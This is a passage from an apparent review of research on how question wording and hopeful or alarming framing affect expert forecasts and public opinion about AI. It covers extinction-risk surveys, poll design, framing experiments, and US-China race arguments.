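The numbers in the questions may explain part of the difference. People asked about 10, 20 and 50 years may infer that 50 years is a sensible period to consider, while people asked about a 90% chance may infer that the event will almost certainly happen at some point. Grace and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they found in both 2016 and 2022 that when people were asked for probabilities, their answers implied later dates. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a survey of 289 machine learning researchers in 2019, also used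 both formats and combined the answers to get a date of 2060.

The two question formats gave answers 17 years apart, while the combined forecast moved only 13 years between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. The shift between years was still real, because the survey asked the same questions both times. Even the later of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was sooner than the combined 2022 forecast of 37. Comparing answers to the same question over time is safer than relying on any single date.

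These results show that wording can change experts' answers too. It is unclear whether expertise reduces the effect, because Grace and colleagues did not ask non-experts the same questions. AI researchers are experts in AI rather than forecasting, and few have practice estimating when every human job could be automated. Wording might affect their answers much less on questions closer to their work, such as how accurate a certain program is.

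### Extinction and safety research

Other wording changes made less difference. Grace and colleagues asked each researcher one of three questions about the probability of something "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Cause named in the question | Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
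| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| "future AI advances", but only "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

The answers are far closer together than the dates were, and Grace and colleagues call them mostly consistent. But the question about extinction from AI advances in general received a lower probability than the one about extinction from losing control of AI. It should have received a higher one, because losing control is only one way AI advances could lead to extinction. Deliberate misuse is another. Based on the published averages, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, although it is small (d ≈ 0.13). Naming a specific way for things to go wrong may make disaster easier to imagine.

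A 2023 study by Karger and colleagues found a much larger effect among college graduates, whose estimates of the risk of extinction from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked, roughly the difference between 1 in 20 and 1 in 20 million. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, the people who gave the low estimates had first seen examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then had to answer in the form "1 in X".

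The two versions differed in more than wording. The lightning example gave people a fact to compare their answer with, and the new format made very small numbers easier to express. It is unclear which version's answers came closer to what people believed.

In the *FAQ*, Katja Grace argues that AI researchers who say "5%" do not really mean one in a million. Someone who meant one in a million but felt obliged to give a whole percentage would enter 0% or 1%. Many researchers also gave answers well above 5%, which are even harder to explain as rounding. If the high estimates came from lack of thought, researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of advanced AI should have given lower ones, but their estimates were similar to or slightly higher than those of other researchers. These are good reasons to doubt that "5%" means one in a million, though they do not rule out a smaller error.

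Another randomized test in the survey found no significant effect. Grace and colleagues asked how much society should prioritize AI safety research, compared with how much it does now. Both versions listed four examples of such research, including making machine learning easier to interpret and studying long-term existential risks. One version added a fifth, finding and reducing bias in AI models. Answers from the two groups, 1,329 people in all, were almost identical (d = −0.03, p = 0.56), and 70% overall wanted safety research to have a higher priority. People may already have had a view on safety research that one more example was unlikely to change, whereas few probably had a date in mind for the automation of all labor.

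### When the report changes the question

The wording of a report can also change what people's answers seem to mean. The Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP, its panel of AI experts, what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%. The institute's report originally presented this as the probability of the scenario itself. The institute has since corrected the wording to match the question, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, a forum post about the panel.

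The two versions can give very different numbers. Suppose every panelist is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of their colleagues to call it rapid. They would all answer 23%, although each thinks the chance of rapid progress is zero. A journalist who reported this as "a 23% chance" would misstate every panelist's view.

### Polls with different options

Most disagreements between polls are harder to interpret than any of these experiments because polls differ in their wording, respondents and timing. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) warn that all three can have a large effect on results. They also note that the field has few established ways to measure attitudes to AI, so each team tends to write its own questions.

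Some pollsters ask about "AI", while others ask about algorithms, robots, automation or digital technologies. In their review, Dreksler and colleagues doubt that the public treats these terms as comparable. Zhang and Dafoe found in their 2019 report that the choice of term affected which applications people thought used the technology, but the review cites the report as finding that it made little difference. Pollsters who rely on the review's summary could wrongly conclude that the terms are interchangeable.

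Studies also differ in how they choose participants. Of the 112 studies Dreksler and colleagues examined, 43% used online volunteers without trying to match them to the population, and only 18% drew people at random. Two polls may therefore disagree for reasons unrelated to their questions.

A single poll can support very different headlines. In a survey by the UK's Office for National Statistics, which Dreksler and colleagues use as a warning, 28% of British adults said that AI had more risks than benefits, 14% said that it had more benefits than risks, and 43% said that the two were about equal. The 28% figure alone suggests that pessimists are a fairly small minority, but they outnumbered optimists two to one.

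A poll that forced people to choose between two statements would not let that 43% stay in the middle. If they split evenly, pessimists would lead by 49.5% to 35.5%. If they split two to one, like the people who had already taken a side, pessimists would lead by about 57% to 28%. The same opinions could then be reported as "28% of Britons are pessimistic about AI" or "most Britons are pessimistic about AI". These splits are hypothetical, since the real survey did not press the undecided to choose, but they show how much a result can depend on whether a poll offers a middle answer. The Pew Research Center asks Americans whether they are more concerned than excited about AI and includes a middle option, so its results are not directly comparable with those of a forced-choice poll.

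Combining two positions in one figure causes a similar problem. In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that over half of the AI researchers in a new survey favored "slowing or stopping frontier AI development". If the figure were 55%, it could include 50% who want to slow down and 5% who want to stop, or 10% who want to slow down and 45% who want to stop. The difference matters to a government because slowing down might mean extra safety tests, while stopping would mean that companies could not train new frontier models.

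It is tempting to compare this with the 2023 survey, in which Grace and colleagues asked about the pace of AI as well.

| Survey | Wording | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | "What rate of global AI progress" over the next five years would make you "most optimistic for humanity's future?" | Slower 35%, current speed 27%, faster 38% |
| Sandle, 2026 | "slowing or stopping frontier AI development" (the article's description) | More than half in favor |

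The difference could have many causes, since this was not a randomized test. Three years of progress may have changed researchers' minds, and the two surveys may have reached different kinds of researchers. "Frontier AI" covers only the most advanced systems, so someone could want to slow those down while hoping for faster progress on programs that detect melanomas. Grace and colleagues also told people to assume that any change of speed would affect all projects equally, which removes the worry that a cautious country or company would fall behind its rivals. Their slowest option, which only 4.8% picked, was "much slower", so anyone who wanted AI development to stop had no closer option.

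## How far do hopeful and alarming articles move opinion?

Reading one hopeful or alarming text about AI usually moves people's general opinion of it by a few percent of the rating scale. The effect can reach a quarter of the scale when the text contains striking figures and people are then asked about exactly what those figures describe. Tone probably accounts for only a small part of that.

The reworded forecasts and percentages in the last section were mostly meant to keep the same meaning. The experiments here use emphasis frames, which stress either AI's benefits or its dangers. Longer texts have more room for facts that the other group never reads, which makes it harder to attribute their effects to how they are written.

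### One sentence and a picture of the Terminator

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) used the shortest texts, in an experiment within a national survey of 1,936 American adults in March 2020. Everyone read a brief definition of AI. One group then read that some people say AI "can make people safer, improve lives, and solve many of the world's problems", which the researchers call a "social progress" frame. Another group read that some say it "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity", a "Pandora's box" frame. A third group read both sentences, and a control group read only the definition.

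Participants then said how strongly they supported or opposed developing AI, publicly funding research on it, and banning it. The researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 to 4, with higher scores meaning more support for AI. The average was 2.59 after the hopeful sentence, 2.50 in the control group and 2.41 after the alarming sentence. Each sentence's average differed from the control group's by 0.09 points, with a margin of error of about 0.12 either way, so neither effect was distinguishable from zero.

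The gap between the hopeful and alarming groups was statistically significant. Bingaman and colleagues report it as d = 0.17, though their published averages and standard deviations imply slightly more:

d = (2.59 − 2.41) / √((0.91² + 0.93²) / 2) = 0.18 / 0.92 ≈ 0.20

The paper's overall average of 2.65 is also inconsistent with its group averages, since none of the four is above 2.59. The effect is small whichever figures are right.

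Some participants also saw pictures of either an Amazon smart speaker and the Siri logo, two friendly-looking household robots, or film villains, including a Terminator robot. The pictures made no significant difference on their own, but they did in combination with the sentences (p = 0.01). Support was highest (2.70) among people who saw the hopeful sentence with the speaker and the Siri logo, and lowest (2.22) among those who saw the alarming sentence with the film villains.

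The half-point gap is between the highest and lowest of 16 groups of about 120 people each. Chance alone would typically put about 0.3 points between the extremes of 16 such groups. But in both extreme groups the picture matched the sentence, which would be unlikely to happen by chance. A matching picture probably strengthens a frame somewhat, though by less than half a point.

The two sentences don't strictly present the same facts, because one is about benefits and the other is about dangers. But neither offers any evidence. Readers learn only that some people hold an opinion that most Americans had already met in films or the news. The Terminator picture contains even less information about real AI. The experiment is therefore a fairly good test of how emphasis and mood affect opinion when readers get almost no new facts, at least in a single sentence.

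### Articles that contradict each other

Longer texts do not always have larger effects. In *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2026) gave 1,151 people one of six newspaper articles about robots that work alongside people in factories. The articles covered jobs, safety and workers' autonomy, with one hopeful and one alarming article on each subject. Each article had a headline, a few sentences and the same picture. The participants matched the German workforce in age and gender.

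The articles on autonomy are ordinary emphasis frames, since both could be true of the same factory. One describes robots taking over monotonous tasks and leaving people more creative work, while the other describes robots controlling the pace of work and monitoring behavior.

In each of the other two pairs, the articles contradict each other. Severe injuries could fall by 30% in one safety article and rise by 30% in the other. Car manufacturing gains 25% in jobs in one employment article and loses 25% in the other. Brauner and colleagues use the injury figures as an example of emphasis framing, but the figures are opposite predictions. A reader who considers robots more dangerous after reading that they cause more injuries is accepting the article's prediction rather than responding to its emphasis.

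Despite this, opinions of factory robots barely differed between the hopeful and alarming groups. On a scale from 0 to 100, the hopeful group rated the robots' benefits 2.0 points higher (d = 0.11), their overall value 3.2 points higher (d = 0.16) and their safety 5.6 points higher (d = 0.31). Readers had noticed the difference in tone, since they rated the alarming articles as much more negative and frightening. People can recognize that an article is alarming without adopting its view, especially when it is a few sentences long and they already have an opinion.

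The paper also claims that alarming articles change how people weigh risks against benefits, so that benefits count for less when people see high risks. This result is doubtful because the published numbers are inconsistent. The averages labeled "perceived risks" are higher after the hopeful articles, which suggests the score measured safety. One table also links higher "risk" scores to a more favorable overall opinion, while another shows the opposite. If the score did measure safety, benefits counted for more, not less, among people who saw high risks.

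### One medical study told as progress or as risk

Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026), in *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, came closer to keeping the facts the same. In August 2025, 862 German adults read a news article about a study in which a chatbot gave better answers to patients' questions than doctors did. The "progress" version stressed the chatbot's usefulness and its role in supporting doctors. The "risk" version stressed uncertainty, possible harm and the question of who would be accountable.

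The researchers also varied how the article described the chatbot. Some participants read a description emphasizing its human-like warmth and empathy, others read one emphasizing its machine-like precision and objectivity, and the rest read neither. Everyone then rated their trust in the AI on a seven-point scale.

Silva Luna and colleagues report that the progress version raised trust by 0.43 points (about 0.3 standard deviations). But their statistical model allowed the effect to depend on the description, so this figure applies only to people who read neither description. Adding the published coefficients gives each group's estimated trust compared with people who read the risk article and neither description, as the table shows. For example, the estimate for people who read the progress article and a machine-like description is 0.43 + 0.48 − 0.48 = 0.43.

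| Article | Neither description | Human-like | Machine-like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0 | +0.28 | +0.48 |
| Progress | +0.43 | +0.31 | +0.43 |

Reading about progress instead of risk made almost no difference to trust among people who also read a human-like description (0.03 points) or a machine-like one (−0.05 points). Averaged over all three columns of the table, the effect was only about 0.14 points. A machine-like description raised trust only among people who had read about risks, so the two gains do not add up, although the abstract seems to suggest they do when it says machine-like wording "further improved trust".

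Silva Luna and colleagues suggest that the descriptions reassured worried readers and were redundant for everyone else. This is plausible, but the pattern depends on unusually low trust in one group of about 144 people. The other five groups are within 0.20 points of each other.

The descriptions may also have changed more than the style. "Precise" and "objective" are compliments, and a reader who has just learned about possible harm has good reason to care whether the chatbot is precise. This may explain why the wording mattered here, while Hou and colleagues, who mostly changed verbs and sentence structure, found no effect of human-like language.

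Many participants may have been answering carelessly. The researchers had planned to exclude anyone who gave the same answer throughout more than one block of questions, but that would have removed 73.5% of the sample, so they raised the limit to five blocks before analyzing the data. This was sensible, but any inattentive readers left in the sample would make any effect of the articles look smaller than it was.

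In a second experiment, 868 people read a hopeful or alarming article about AI and labor shortages, then asked a chatbot about brain–computer interfaces. Which article they read made no significant difference to their trust in the chatbot. People who read the hopeful version were less afraid, and less fearful people trusted the chatbot more, but the researchers estimate that this reduction in fear raised trust by only about 0.05 points on the seven-point scale. Because only the articles were randomly assigned, other differences between fearful and calm people may explain the link between fear and trust. An article about labor shortages also gives readers little reason to change their opinion of a chatbot that is explaining something else.

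### Good and bad news about AI's energy use

In 2024, Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen ran an experiment with 3,165 people using mock articles of about 400 words. The positive articles raised beliefs about AI's impact by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale, and the negative ones lowered them by 0.80. The gap of 1.2 points is a fifth of the scale. At this length, articles about benefits and articles about dangers almost inevitably differ in the information they give as well as in tone.

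*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) found an even larger gap using a single paragraph. The researchers recruited 2,142 Americans from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. One group read that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050, and that it could cut the buildings' carbon emissions by up to 90% if combined with energy-efficiency policies and low-carbon electricity. Another group read that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland, and that AI's worldwide electricity use could come to rival that of the Netherlands, Argentina or Sweden. A control group read neither text.

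The table shows results on scales from −100 to 100. An asterisk marks effects with a p-value above 0.05 in an ordinary two-sided test.

| Outcome | Control average | Hopeful text | Alarming text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the environment | 8.5 | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| AI's effect on humanity | 32.8 | +1.8* | −10.5 |
| Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies | 41.7 | −4.2* | +5.4* |
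| Support for subsidizing AI-enabled heating and cooling | 6.7 | +15.4 | −6.3 |
| Preference for an AI thermostat over an ordinary one | −19.6 | +11.2 | +2.3* |
| Plans to use chatbots more | 25.9 | −0.6* | −9.3 |

The hopeful and alarming texts left their readers about 50 points apart on AI's effect on the environment, a quarter of the scale. Readers' own beliefs were more moderate than what they thought the texts claimed. When asked what the text claimed, the hopeful groups gave average answers above +70 and the alarming groups below −70, but their own beliefs averaged only about +29 and −21. Both texts also made people feel slightly less informed about AI and the environment, perhaps because they learned about a side of the subject they had not considered.

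Answers to the environment question were also the easiest to change, because it asked about what the text described. The effects on support for regulation were small. Someone can believe that AI uses a lot of electricity and still not want new rules for it. Brodeur and colleagues count the alarming text's effect on support for regulation as statistically significant because they used a one-sided test, which they had announced in advance.

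The researchers also told half of each group that the figures came from a scientific source and the other half that they came from a news article. The source made little difference. The hopeful text moved beliefs about the environment by 20.4 points when it cited scientists and 20.7 when it cited the news, and the alarming text moved them by 28.4 and 30.4 points, respectively. The hopeful and alarming texts contained different facts, but the two versions of each text differed only in their source. The contrast between sources was weak because the news articles were also reporting on research, so the result does not show that readers would trust an AI company's press release as much as a scientist.

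The hopeful and alarming texts clearly did not present the same facts. One group learned about savings in buildings, and the other learned about the electricity that AI consumes. Most participants had probably never seen either set of figures, and someone who learns that AI could use as much electricity as a country can reasonably change their mind about its environmental impact.

Although each text's effect came from information rather than loaded words, the information was selective and could leave readers with a distorted view. Readers of the hopeful text could easily credit AI with the whole 90% cut in emissions, but that figure includes the effects of other policies and cleaner electricity. The Ireland comparison describes what would happen if every Google search used AI, not what was happening at the time.

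### Does alarm outweigh hope?

In Palm and colleagues' experiment, the negative articles had twice the effect of the positive ones. People may simply be more sensitive to bad news about AI, since the ratio is close to that in prospect theory, where losses weigh 2.25 times as much as equal gains.

This does not follow, because the bad news may have been worse than the good news was good. Let λ be how much more heavily people weigh a harm than an equally large benefit. Then, roughly,

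effect of alarm / effect of hope = λ × (strength of alarming argument / strength of hopeful argument)

A ratio of 2 could mean that the arguments were equally strong and people weighed harm twice as heavily as benefit, or that people weighed the two equally and the alarming argument was twice as strong. Suppose one article reports that the mole program saves each patient ten minutes, and another that it misses half of all melanomas. The second will change opinions much more, even among readers who weigh good and bad news equally.

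In Brodeur and colleagues' study, the alarming text had the larger effect on beliefs about the environment, humanity and future chatbot use, while the hopeful text had the larger effect on support for subsidies and interest in AI thermostats. The researchers suggest that each text had most influence on the questions closest to its subject. The hopeful text was about buildings, while the alarming one was about AI in general and mentioned ChatGPT by name.

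Even the difference on the environment question is uncertain. The effects were 29.4 and 20.5 points, but both were measured against the same control group, and they would have been equal if that group had happened to average 4.4 points lower. Based on the published standard errors, a difference this large would arise by chance more than one time in ten if hopeful and alarming articles moved opinion by the same amount.

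Bingaman and colleagues found that their two sentences moved support equally, by 0.09 points in opposite directions. But with effects that small, one sentence's true effect could still be twice the other's. The other two experiments cannot show which frame had the larger effect because neither included a group that read no frame.

Readers' starting opinions can also make alarming articles move opinion more than hopeful ones. On the humanity question, Brodeur and colleagues' control group averaged 32.8, which left about twice as much room on the scale for the average to fall as to rise. Optimistic people may also find warnings more surprising than promises.

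Their participants seem to have been unusually optimistic. The control group leaned slightly toward thinking AI would help the environment. But according to AP-NORC's *Public attitudes toward climate policy, technology, and the environment* (2025), Americans are nearly twice as likely to say AI will do the environment more harm than good as to say the opposite. In a national Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in February and March 2026, only 17% of Americans expected AI to have a positive impact on the country over the next decade, while 42% expected a negative one. The questions differ, so these comparisons are rough, but good news might have more effect on a pessimistic public than it did on these participants.

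A fair test would need a control group and hopeful and alarming arguments that other people had already rated as equally strong. Brauner and colleagues' safety articles were suitable, since injuries rise or fall in them by the same 30%. If the study had included people who read no article, it could have measured whether a 30% increase moves opinion further than a 30% decrease. The evidence does not yet show that alarm is generally more persuasive than hope in articles about AI.

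### How much of the effect is tone?

None of these experiments kept the facts fixed and changed only the tone, but we can still compare texts that gave readers little new information with texts that gave them a lot. To make the results comparable, the table shows the gap between the hopeful and alarming groups as a percentage of the full length of each rating scale.

| Experiment | What people read | Gap between groups | Did both groups get the same facts? |
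|---|---|---|---|
| Bingaman and colleagues | One sentence | 4.5% | No, but neither sentence gave evidence |
| Brauner and colleagues | A few sentences | 2% to 6% | No, and some facts were opposites |
| Silva Luna and colleagues, first experiment | A short article | 2% on average, 7% with neither description | Same study, but different points about it |
| Palm and colleagues | About 400 words | 20% | Almost certainly not |
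| Brodeur and colleagues, environment question | One paragraph with figures | 25% | No |

The results in the table suggest that people respond more to specific new information than to an alarming or enthusiastic style. Bingaman and colleagues' warning about "the end of humanity" has the most dramatic wording but had little effect. The largest gap came from Brodeur and colleagues' paragraphs, which are fairly dry and full of terawatt-hours and percentages.

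The size of the effect also depends on the question. Brodeur and colleagues' two groups were 25% of the scale apart on AI's effect on the environment, but only 6% apart on its effect on humanity. The 6% gap is close to what the first three experiments found for general opinions and trust. So part of the difference between the large and small effects comes from how closely the question matched the text. An article about electricity may change someone's views on electricity a lot and their views on AI only a little.

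Tone alone probably moves general opinions of AI by no more than about 5% of the scale after one reading, and perhaps by much less. In Brauner and colleagues' experiment, opposite tones and contradictory facts together produced gaps of only 2% to 6%. This estimate rests on a handful of experiments that used different scales and questions. A single sentence has little room for tone, so a long, vivid article might do more. The "Doomsday" packet that Hou and colleagues used can't test this, because it added new facts as well as alarming language.

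Tone may have a clearer effect on what readers think of the article itself. *When AI Rewrites the News* (2026) used language models to rewrite real news articles, varying the framing and the extremity of the sentiment separately. About 180 Americans read the rewritten articles, and another 45 served as a baseline. Extreme sentiment increased negative emotions and made the articles seem less trustworthy. Even balanced articles seemed more biased when the language was extreme. With so few people per group, the experiment could miss modest effects, and it measured reactions to the articles rather than opinions about AI. But it suggests that writers who exaggerate to persuade readers may lose their trust.

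## Does stressing one danger change what people think of the others?

Warning people about one danger of AI seems to add to their worries without making them care less about the others, at least when researchers question them right after they read the warning. It is less clear whether the same is true of newspapers, funders and governments, which have limited space, money and time.

### The "distraction" dispute

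In 2023, an editorial in the journal *Nature* told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, which responds to the editorial, counts the *Nature* writers among the critics who want less discussion of human extinction and more of AI's immediate risks, such as biased decisions and misinformation. The UK's House of Lords also called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, though it did not rule out a catastrophe, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. Some critics add that talk of extinction suits technology companies.

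*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that one worry about AI usually adds to another, and that people should generally assume that claims of one worry distracting from another are false.

Stressing one danger of AI could plausibly make readers either less or more worried about the others. Someone who has just read about extinction may find a biased hiring program trivial by comparison, or may start to distrust AI in general and worry more about the hiring program too.

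### Headlines about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether stressing one danger of AI changes what people think of the others. They recruited 10,800 people through Prolific, none of whom took part twice. They surveyed 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

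One group saw five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a catastrophic threat to humanity. A second group saw five about AI's immediate harms, a third saw five about its benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*. Because the style was much the same throughout, any differences between the groups probably come from the content rather than the tone.

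Participants rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table compares people who saw the catastrophe headlines with the control group. The last column shows whether the difference remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

| Rating | Survey | Scale | Difference | Significant? |
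|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause catastrophe | February | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| Capability to cause catastrophe | June | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| Capability to cause catastrophe | June | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | No |
| Capability to cause immediate harms | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| Capability to cause immediate harms | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | No |
| Capability to cause immediate harms | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | No |
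| Likelihood of immediate harms | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harms | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | No (p = 0.051) |
| Impact of immediate harms | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | No |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 6% to 7% of the scale on the five-point questions. Six of the last seven rows are positive, but most should have been negative if the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms.

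The best evidence for distraction is the exception, which came from the May survey. People who had read about catastrophe thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened, though the result only just missed significance after correction. The result did not appear in the larger June survey. Averaging the two results, weighted by their approximate precision, gives a drop of 0.15 to 0.2 points, or about 2% of the scale, with a margin of error of about 0.2 points either way. A small distraction effect is therefore possible, but a large one is unlikely.

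All groups thought immediate harms were more likely than catastrophe and that AI was more capable of causing them. University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* therefore describes people as more worried about present risks. But participants rated the impact of the two kinds of risk about equally, as if a catastrophe for humanity would be about as significant as biased software or misinformation. They probably judged each outcome by its own standard. If so, the ratings are more useful for comparing groups than for comparing dangers.

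Hearing about a real case of harm may also make catastrophic risks seem more plausible. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports this pattern in focus groups, though a consultancy's focus groups are weak evidence of cause and effect.

### Concern can grow while attention shrinks

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are good evidence about what individuals think just after reading a few headlines. But many of the critics care more about news coverage, research funding and lawmakers' time, which the experiments did not measure.

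One danger can lose attention even if nobody worries about it any less. Suppose a lawmaker spends ten hours a month on two AI dangers, biased software and extinction, and divides the time in proportion to how much each worries her. She rates her worry about bias at 7 out of 10 and her worry about extinction at 3, so she spends seven hours on bias. Alarming headlines then raise her worry about extinction to 5, while her worry about bias stays at 7. She now spends 10 × 7 / (7 + 5) ≈ 5.8 hours on bias. Her answers to a survey about worry would still seem to show that the headlines had not distracted her from bias, because her rating for it did not change.

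Fear of extinction might instead lead her to spend 20 hours a month on AI, which would give her more time for work on bias than before. Researchers would need to track budgets, news pages and parliamentary calendars over time to find out which happens.

Exposure to warnings about AI has also grown since 2024. Fortune (2026) reports that a post by Jacob Coxon about the dangers of AI passed 100 million views within days in September 2026, compared with 6.1 million for a similar post that Jan Leike wrote on leaving OpenAI in May 2024. Survey results based on five headlines may be a poor guide to the effect of a warning that spreads that widely.

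### A politician's warning about jobs

A survey about jobs comes closer to testing people's limited attention, although its main purpose was to study political campaigns. In October and November 2024, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy for *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026). A control group of 3,304 read nothing, and the rest each read one of three short statements by a fictitious politician.

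The hopeful statement predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised policies to promote automation and AI. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs, lower wages and worse conditions, with the benefits going to "tech tycoons", and promised to protect workers. The balanced one called the future uncertain, described both possibilities and promised both kinds of policy. All three were campaign rhetoric rather than information about job losses, and none contained any figures. People who asked for government action after reading them may have been responding to the promise as much as to the prediction.

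Participants said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and gave two arguments for their view. They could also say they were willing to sign a petition. The table shows differences from the control group in percentage points, with an asterisk marking the one difference that was not significant.

| Statement | Wants intervention | Argues from job losses | Willing to sign a petition |
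|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeful | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | +0.8* |

The pessimistic statement did not significantly change how many people raised objections to AI other than job losses, such as threats to security or to human values (p = 0.93), although each person could give only two arguments and one about jobs could easily have replaced one of these. In Italy, however, arguments about job losses rose by 17.3 points and other objections fell by 5.2, so some people there may have replaced one worry with another.

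People who read the pessimistic statement wanted more government action, but they did not seem more afraid for their own jobs. Battiston and colleagues asked them afterward how likely they were to lose their job to automation or AI within five years, and the answers did not differ significantly between the groups. Battiston and colleagues take this as a sign that people were thinking about society as a whole rather than their own jobs. They cannot show whether the statement made people expect more job losses overall, because they asked what AI would do to employment before anyone read a statement.

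Wanting "intervention" also did not lead people to want particular policies. All three statements, including the hopeful one, slightly raised support for regulation, redistribution and education, by similar amounts. Reading about the subject at all may have made people favor action.

Another possible explanation is that the statements filtered out impatient people. Anyone who read one had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing, and some gave up. The control group had no such questions. People who persevered may also tend to tick more boxes in a list of policies. Battiston and colleagues got much the same results after adjusting for differences in age, gender, income, education and employment, but those characteristics don't measure patience.

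Comparing the statements with each other largely avoids this problem. Support for intervention was 9.3 points higher after the pessimistic statement than after the hopeful one, and support for taxing companies that use robots was also clearly higher. So the content of the statements mattered, though more for the general question than for most of the policies. Baobao Zhang's earlier *No Rage Against Machines* (Berkman Klein Center, 2019) similarly reports that, in three experiments, making people more aware of workplace automation did not increase their support for policies to prepare workers for it.

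The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 10.8 points in Italy, 6.3 in the United States and 2.7 in Germany, although Battiston and colleagues describe their results as similar across the three countries. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between Italy and Germany about 1% of the time.

### A race, a war or a shared danger

Some dangers compete more directly, because reducing one may increase the other. The US may fall behind China if it slows its military AI projects to avoid an arms race, but speeding them up may make a war more likely.

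Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, tested how Americans respond to each side of this problem, in the same survey that compared names for AI. All participants first read that, according to leading analysts, an AI arms race between the US and China was beginning. A control group read nothing more. The others read one of three short news articles:

- The "nationalist" article argued that the US should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior National Security Council official.
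- The "war" article warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, and quoted Elon Musk.
- The "common humanity" article gave the same warning, but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Participants then said whether the US should invest more in military AI, even if this made the race worse, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages. On average, they weakly agreed with both.

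In the Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, only the war article had a clear effect, lowering agreement with military investment by 27%. None of the articles clearly changed support for cooperation.

The 27% is hard to compare with other results because a percentage change in an average rating depends on where the scale starts. If an average falls from 0.5 to 0.3 on a scale from −2 to 2, it has dropped 40%. If the same answers were recorded on a scale from 1 to 5, the average would fall from 3.5 to 3.3, a drop of 6%.

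Zhang and Dafoe also suggest that the war article made people more likely to see investment and cooperation as incompatible, but the evidence for this is weak. In the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C*, the correlation between the two answers is −0.12 among people who read the war article and −0.06 in the control group. With about 500 people per group, chance could easily explain the difference.

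The experiment is a weak test of whether arms-race language itself changes opinions. The control group also read about an arms race, so the nationalist article may have added little. The war and common humanity articles both warned of war, but they quoted different people and ended differently, so it is unclear why only one had an effect.

### Newer evidence on rivalry with China

More recent experiments address different questions, so they neither confirm nor contradict the 2019 result. *US-China Tech Decoupling Increases Willingness to Share Personal Data in China* reports that Chinese internet users became more willing to share their data with private companies after being reminded of either the AI competition with the US or American sanctions on Chinese technology firms. Here, stressing one danger seems to have made people less cautious about another. The researchers think nationalism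 is the likely reason.

In *International Competition and Technological Preferences*, Zhang and Zu asked 199 Americans whether the government should encourage or restrict a technology. Support was about half a standard deviation lower when a foreign country owned it. This pilot study varied ownership, a fact relevant to that judgment, so it provides little evidence about how people respond to talk of a race.

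Warnings about China can change American opinion on other subjects. *Do external threats increase bipartisanship in the United States* found that these warnings shifted foreign-policy preferences no matter who delivered them. The study did not cover AI, but it suggests that a threat from China can affect opinion even though it is familiar.

Poll results differ on how much the threat of China leading in AI affects support for regulation. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter rules even if the US might lose its lead. The advocacy group America's New Majority Project concludes from its own poll that the prospect of Chinese leadership can reduce support for restrictions.

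Both could be right. Suppose 75% of voters want stricter rules when a question leaves out China, and 55% want them when it mentions losing the lead. The race argument would then have reduced support by 20 points, but a majority would still want stricter rules. Swartz's poll cannot show whether this happened, because it did not randomly give some voters a version of the question without China.

Lawmakers may respond to the race argument more than voters do. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that the race with China has become a central reason for limiting AI regulation in the US, and cites Senator Ted Cruz, who said the country should out-innovate China rather than "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". If lawmakers are persuaded by this argument, it could hold back regulation without changing public opinion. But a speech is weak evidence that the argument changed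 a politician's mind, since a senator who already opposed regulation would have good reason to use it.

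## What tone does the press take, and does it shape public opinion?

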